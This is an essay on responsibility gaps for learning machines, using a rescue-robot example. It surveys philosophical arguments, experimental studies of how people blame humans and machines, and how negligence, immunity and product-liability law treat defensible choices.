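The modern debate began in 2004, when the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. People normally answer for a machine because they control it and can foresee what it will do. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so its makers and operators can't fully control or predict it. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to hold them responsible, and that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. Robert Sparrow similarly argued that the more autonomous a weapon is, the more it can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and that punishing the weapon itself would be pointless.

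Those who deny the gap usually look at what people knew when they put the machine to work:

- If they knew that it would do harm of this kind, they are to blame for using it.
- If they didn't know but should have, they are to blame for not finding out.
- If they couldn't reasonably have known, the harm was an accident, and people have always suffered accidents for which nobody was to blame.

The last case is the hardest for this reply because a company can know that a learning machine will sometimes do harm without being able to foresee any particular harm. But the company chose to take that general risk, and people can ask whether the benefits justified it.

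Another reply is that too many people are responsible, which the philosopher Maximilian Kiener calls *responsibility abundance*. Designers, managers and users all contribute, so it is hard to say how much each should answer for. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that much of the dispute repeats an older one about *reactive attitudes*, such as resentment and gratitude. If being responsible means being a fitting target for resentment, a burned firefighter may find nobody responsible. But a company or a fire service can still be responsible in the sense of having to answer for what happened and put it right.

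An unranked choice is a different problem from the one Matthias described. In his cases, something has gone wrong and no person can fairly be blamed for it. In the rescue, the commander is answerable for the choice, but nothing about the choice is blameworthy. The formal definition of a gap, under which no member could have prevented the harm, doesn't exactly fit either situation. A robot with a fixed weight of 0.55 is completely predictable when it compares A with B, so its designers can't claim that it surprised them.

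### Value choices made during design

In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) find hard choices in four activities that developers keep returning to as they develop an AI system, long before any emergency. For the rescue robot, the four might be as follows.

| Activity | Value choice | Example for the rescue robot |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the problem | Whom to include, and how to reach a decision | Whether firefighters and residents help to set the weights |
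| Choosing features | What the model represents and what it leaves out | Scoring survival and safety, but not lasting trauma |
| Optimising | Which criteria and tests count as success | Fixing *w* at 0.55 because test rescues went well |
| Integrating | Whether people can leave or object | Whether a crew can refuse a plan or challenge the weights |

Dobbe and colleagues want developers to identify these choices and give the people affected a way to object, both before and after the system goes into use, rather than decide on everyone else's behalf. If the objections persist and people can't agree, not building the system should remain an option.

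*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019), an earlier paper by the same team, shows how easily responsibility for such a choice gets lost. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) loaded arrest photographs into Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, and searched for members of Congress. Rekognition wrongly matched several members, 40% of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for such a serious use. Lowering the threshold produces more false matches but misses fewer true ones, so somebody has to decide how to trade one error against the other. Because Amazon had left that decision to its customers, it could blame the ACLU for choosing badly.

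The 2021 paper makes a good case that designers are responsible for more than bugs, but it is less clear about how to divide the blame. Dobbe and colleagues point out that developers have limited power, since a few large companies control much of the software they build on. They also apply Ruth Chang's idea of parity to groups whose members have different interests, which includes ordinary disagreements as well as hard choices. Consulting people helps with both, but it doesn't pass the blame to them. A firefighters' union that objected to the weights and lost is no more responsible for them than it was before.

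Users and designers may also need different justifications for the same decision. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks on whose behalf an artificial agent acts when it can't be responsible itself. It might act for an individual user, or for a designer or regulator who controls many such agents. The answer matters most when the agent takes risks. Suppose one plan is certain to save one of two victims, while another has a 60% chance of saving both and a 40% chance of saving neither. A commander who faces this choice once could reasonably take the certain rescue. A manufacturer whose robots will face it a thousand times can expect the risky plan to save about 1,200 people instead of 1,000, so it has a strong reason to program the robots to choose that plan.

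If a robot gambles and both victims die, the manufacturer can defend the policy by pointing to the total. The commander may not accept that defence, and she didn't write the program. It seems unfair to Thoma to hold users responsible for choices they had no control over and that make sense only from the designer's position. Thoma also sees a problem for the popular view that users and designers share responsibility, because their positions can call for different decisions.

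Some philosophers propose letting users adjust an agent's moral settings, which would give them more control and so more responsibility. If commanders could set *w* anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, each could fairly be held responsible for the setting she chose. The designers would still be responsible for the range and for the default, which many commanders would probably never change.

### Does drawing lots release anyone?

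If the robot draws lots between A and B and A comes up, it may seem that nobody chose A. Wang argues that randomising breaks the causal chain between an agent's internal states and its choice, and so "partially releases" the agent from accountability. Wang has AI agents in mind, but the argument should apply to people too, so the commander is a good test case.

Making the final step random does not make her any less answerable for deciding to hold the lottery and choosing what went into it. If she included plan C and C came up, she would have to explain why it was in the draw. If she gave A nine chances in ten, the crew could ask why their safety got only one. If she tossed the coin again after a result she disliked, she would be choosing the outcome herself.

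The only question a commander can't answer after a fair coin toss between A and B is why the team took A instead of B, and a commander who just picks A can't answer it either. Both can explain why A was acceptable, and the one who tossed the coin can add that she gave victims and rescuers the same chance. The coin toss therefore reduces her accountability very little.

Wang's argument is more convincing about what a choice reveals. If the commander had thought it over and come to care more about the victims, choosing A would have shown something about her that people could admire or criticise. The coin's result doesn't reflect her values. That difference is real, but it concerns her character more than her duty to account for the decision.

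Wang also claims that if AI agents can be accountable at all, they can be accountable for a hard choice only when they resolve it by forming a preference through deliberation. This seems too strong, because people often hold each other accountable for arbitrary choices. They ask whether the chosen option was acceptable and whether it was appropriate to choose arbitrarily. A team that draws lots should therefore record who decided to do so, which plans were in the draw and what the odds were.

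### The supervisor who takes the blame

A fire service could try to avoid these difficulties by requiring a human to approve every plan. Suppose the robot shows the commander "A 0.62, B 0.58" and gives her ten seconds to object. She doesn't, and a firefighter suffers burns. The plan will be recorded as approved by a human, even though she had only two scores and ten seconds to judge it.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a supervisor with little real control can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

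The commander had the power to stop the plan, but she didn't know the choice was hard and had no time to find out. That power alone did not give her meaningful human control. She would deserve blame for how she supervised only if she knew there was a decision to make, had enough time and information to make it, and could say no without being punished for slowing the team down.

A commander who had all this but approved plan after plan without reading them would still be careless in the ordinary sense. Someone who agrees to supervise a robot while knowing that nobody could do it properly also shares some blame for the arrangement. Most of that blame belongs to the people who designed the role, because they could have foreseen that a tired person with ten seconds to decide would nearly always approve the robot's plan.

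### Whom do people blame?

People's reactions affect careers, lawsuits and trust, even though they don't settle who deserves blame. The early experiments used dilemmas in which one person's death would save several others. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 people. Participants expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice the one person, and blamed robots more than humans for failing to do so.

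Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, tested whether a robot's appearance affects how people blame it. In their first experiment, 633 people read about a runaway train in a coal mine. A repairman, a robot or a stationary AI could leave the train on course, killing four miners, or switch it to a side track, killing one. Participants then rated how much blame the decision-maker deserved. They blamed humans more for switching the train and robots more for leaving it. This difference appeared when a picture showed a mechanical-looking robot, but not when it showed a humanoid one.

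The wording of a study's story and question can also affect people's judgments. Malle and Scheutz report that the difference can disappear when the story dwells on the potential victims. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports that an asymmetry between good and bad outcomes reversed after the researchers removed descriptions of mental states from their stories and clarified the question. A result that depends on such details is a poor guide to how a crew would judge a real robot. Culture may matter less, since *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, reports parallel patterns of blame in the United States and Japan.

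In these stories, the decision-maker can choose to do nothing, whereas the rescue team has to act under either plan. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on a rescue dilemma that didn't offer that choice. A robot could save either one innocent accident victim or two people who had caused the accident. Participants judged it more favourably when it saved the innocent victim. So people don't simply want robots to save the greatest number, and a designer who relied on the earlier results might be surprised by their reaction.

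Teams also raise the question of how people divide blame. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) asked people about stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver far more than the other, whether it was a human or a machine. In the first study, average blame ratings were above 80 for the driver at fault and about 20 for the other.

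The pattern changed when both drivers made a mistake, the main driver by failing to swerve and the second by failing to step in. Participants then rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine. A machine that was the main driver scored 57 if its partner was human and 68 if its partner was another machine, although it had done the same thing in both cases. Participants rated human and machine drivers as equally competent, so low expectations of machines don't explain the difference.

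A third study by Awad and colleagues is closer to a hard choice, because the drivers had to hit either one pedestrian or five. A driver who overrode the better choice and hit the five got a rating of about 40, while the driver who had chosen to hit the one got a little under 30. People no longer blamed humans more than machines, even when both drivers chose the worse outcome. When someone will die either way, people apparently blame a bad choice less harshly but still assign some blame for a good one. The commander who takes A should therefore expect some blame even if she deserves none.

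Two recent sets of studies seem to disagree about whether humans get more blame than machines. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine acted independently. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, human or machine. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

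Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that humans get more of the blame. In four studies, 1,801 people read about two-member teams that made a harmful mistake while processing bank loans. Nothing in the story showed which member had caused the mistake. Participants rated the human's responsibility on a 100-point scale, sometimes imagining themselves in that role.

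| Mistake | Whose responsibility | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (study 1) | Participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Serious lending misconduct (study 2) | Someone else's | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| Filing error (study 2) | Someone else's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Irresponsible lending (study 3) | Participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discrimination (study 4) | Someone else's | 64.1 | 55.1 |
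| Discrimination (study 4) | Participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 |

Working with an AI raised the human's share by 7 to 14 points, even when participants were judging themselves and had every reason to blame the machine. Nyilasy and colleagues trace the effect to autonomy. People saw the AI as carrying out a narrow role within limits that others had set, so they treated the human as the one with real discretion. Whether they thought the AI had a mind didn't explain the result. (It can matter elsewhere. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people who see a mind in an AI blame it more, and warned that companies might use AI as a scapegoat.)

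The two sets of results are consistent if people first look for a visible fault and blame the human when they can't find one. Meier and colleagues told participants which party had broken a norm, while Nyilasy and colleagues did not. An unranked choice would usually resemble the second case, because a careful team leaves no visible fault. If so, the supervisor with ten seconds to object is likely to be blamed, because people will tend to assume that she had the discretion, and she may even agree.

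That prediction goes beyond the evidence. Nyilasy and colleagues studied mistakes at a bank, didn't register their plans in advance, and only asked participants to imagine the situation. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes the wider evidence on blaming machines as mixed and strongly dependent on context. Still, a service that wants to treat its commanders fairly shouldn't rely on the public, or on the commanders themselves, to notice how little control the commanders had.

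### How does the law treat a defensible choice?

Negligence mainly depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, and most legal systems don't ask whether two options were unranked. A commander who reasonably took plan A would usually not be negligent, even if B would have prevented the burns. American courts also consider a sudden emergency when they judge whether a person acted reasonably, but this does little to help someone whose own carelessness created the emergency. The law therefore separates the choice from the faults around it, much as the moral argument does.

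Public bodies often have further protection. Under the US Federal Tort Claims Act, people can't sue the federal government over decisions that involve discretion and rest on policy judgments, and many states protect local services similarly. This protection doesn't cover breaking a mandatory rule. If a fire service has ordered its crews to take the more careful plan whenever two plans are unranked, a commander who takes A may lose the protection she would have had without the order.

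Manufacturers face stricter rules. In the European Union, a company must pay for injuries caused by its defective product even if the company was not negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A revised directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly includes software and makes it easier for injured people to prove their case when the technology is very complex. A robot that takes plan A isn't obviously defective, because A was an acceptable plan. An injured firefighter might do better to argue that the robot was defective because it told the commander that A was better and gave no sign that she had a choice.

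Awad and colleagues fear that when a human and a machine both make mistakes, American juries will blame the human, leaving manufacturers with too little reason to improve their systems. They suggest that cars with shared control may need federal safety rules. However, their evidence comes from ordinary accidents, and the effect didn't appear in their dilemma study.

The law can also require payment without finding anyone at fault. Workers' compensation schemes generally cover a firefighter injured on duty, whoever was to blame. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, an American case from 1910, a ship's crew kept the ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and it battered the dock. The court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. The ruling concerned damage to property, so a victim injured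 under plan B could not rely on it alone to claim against the fire service.
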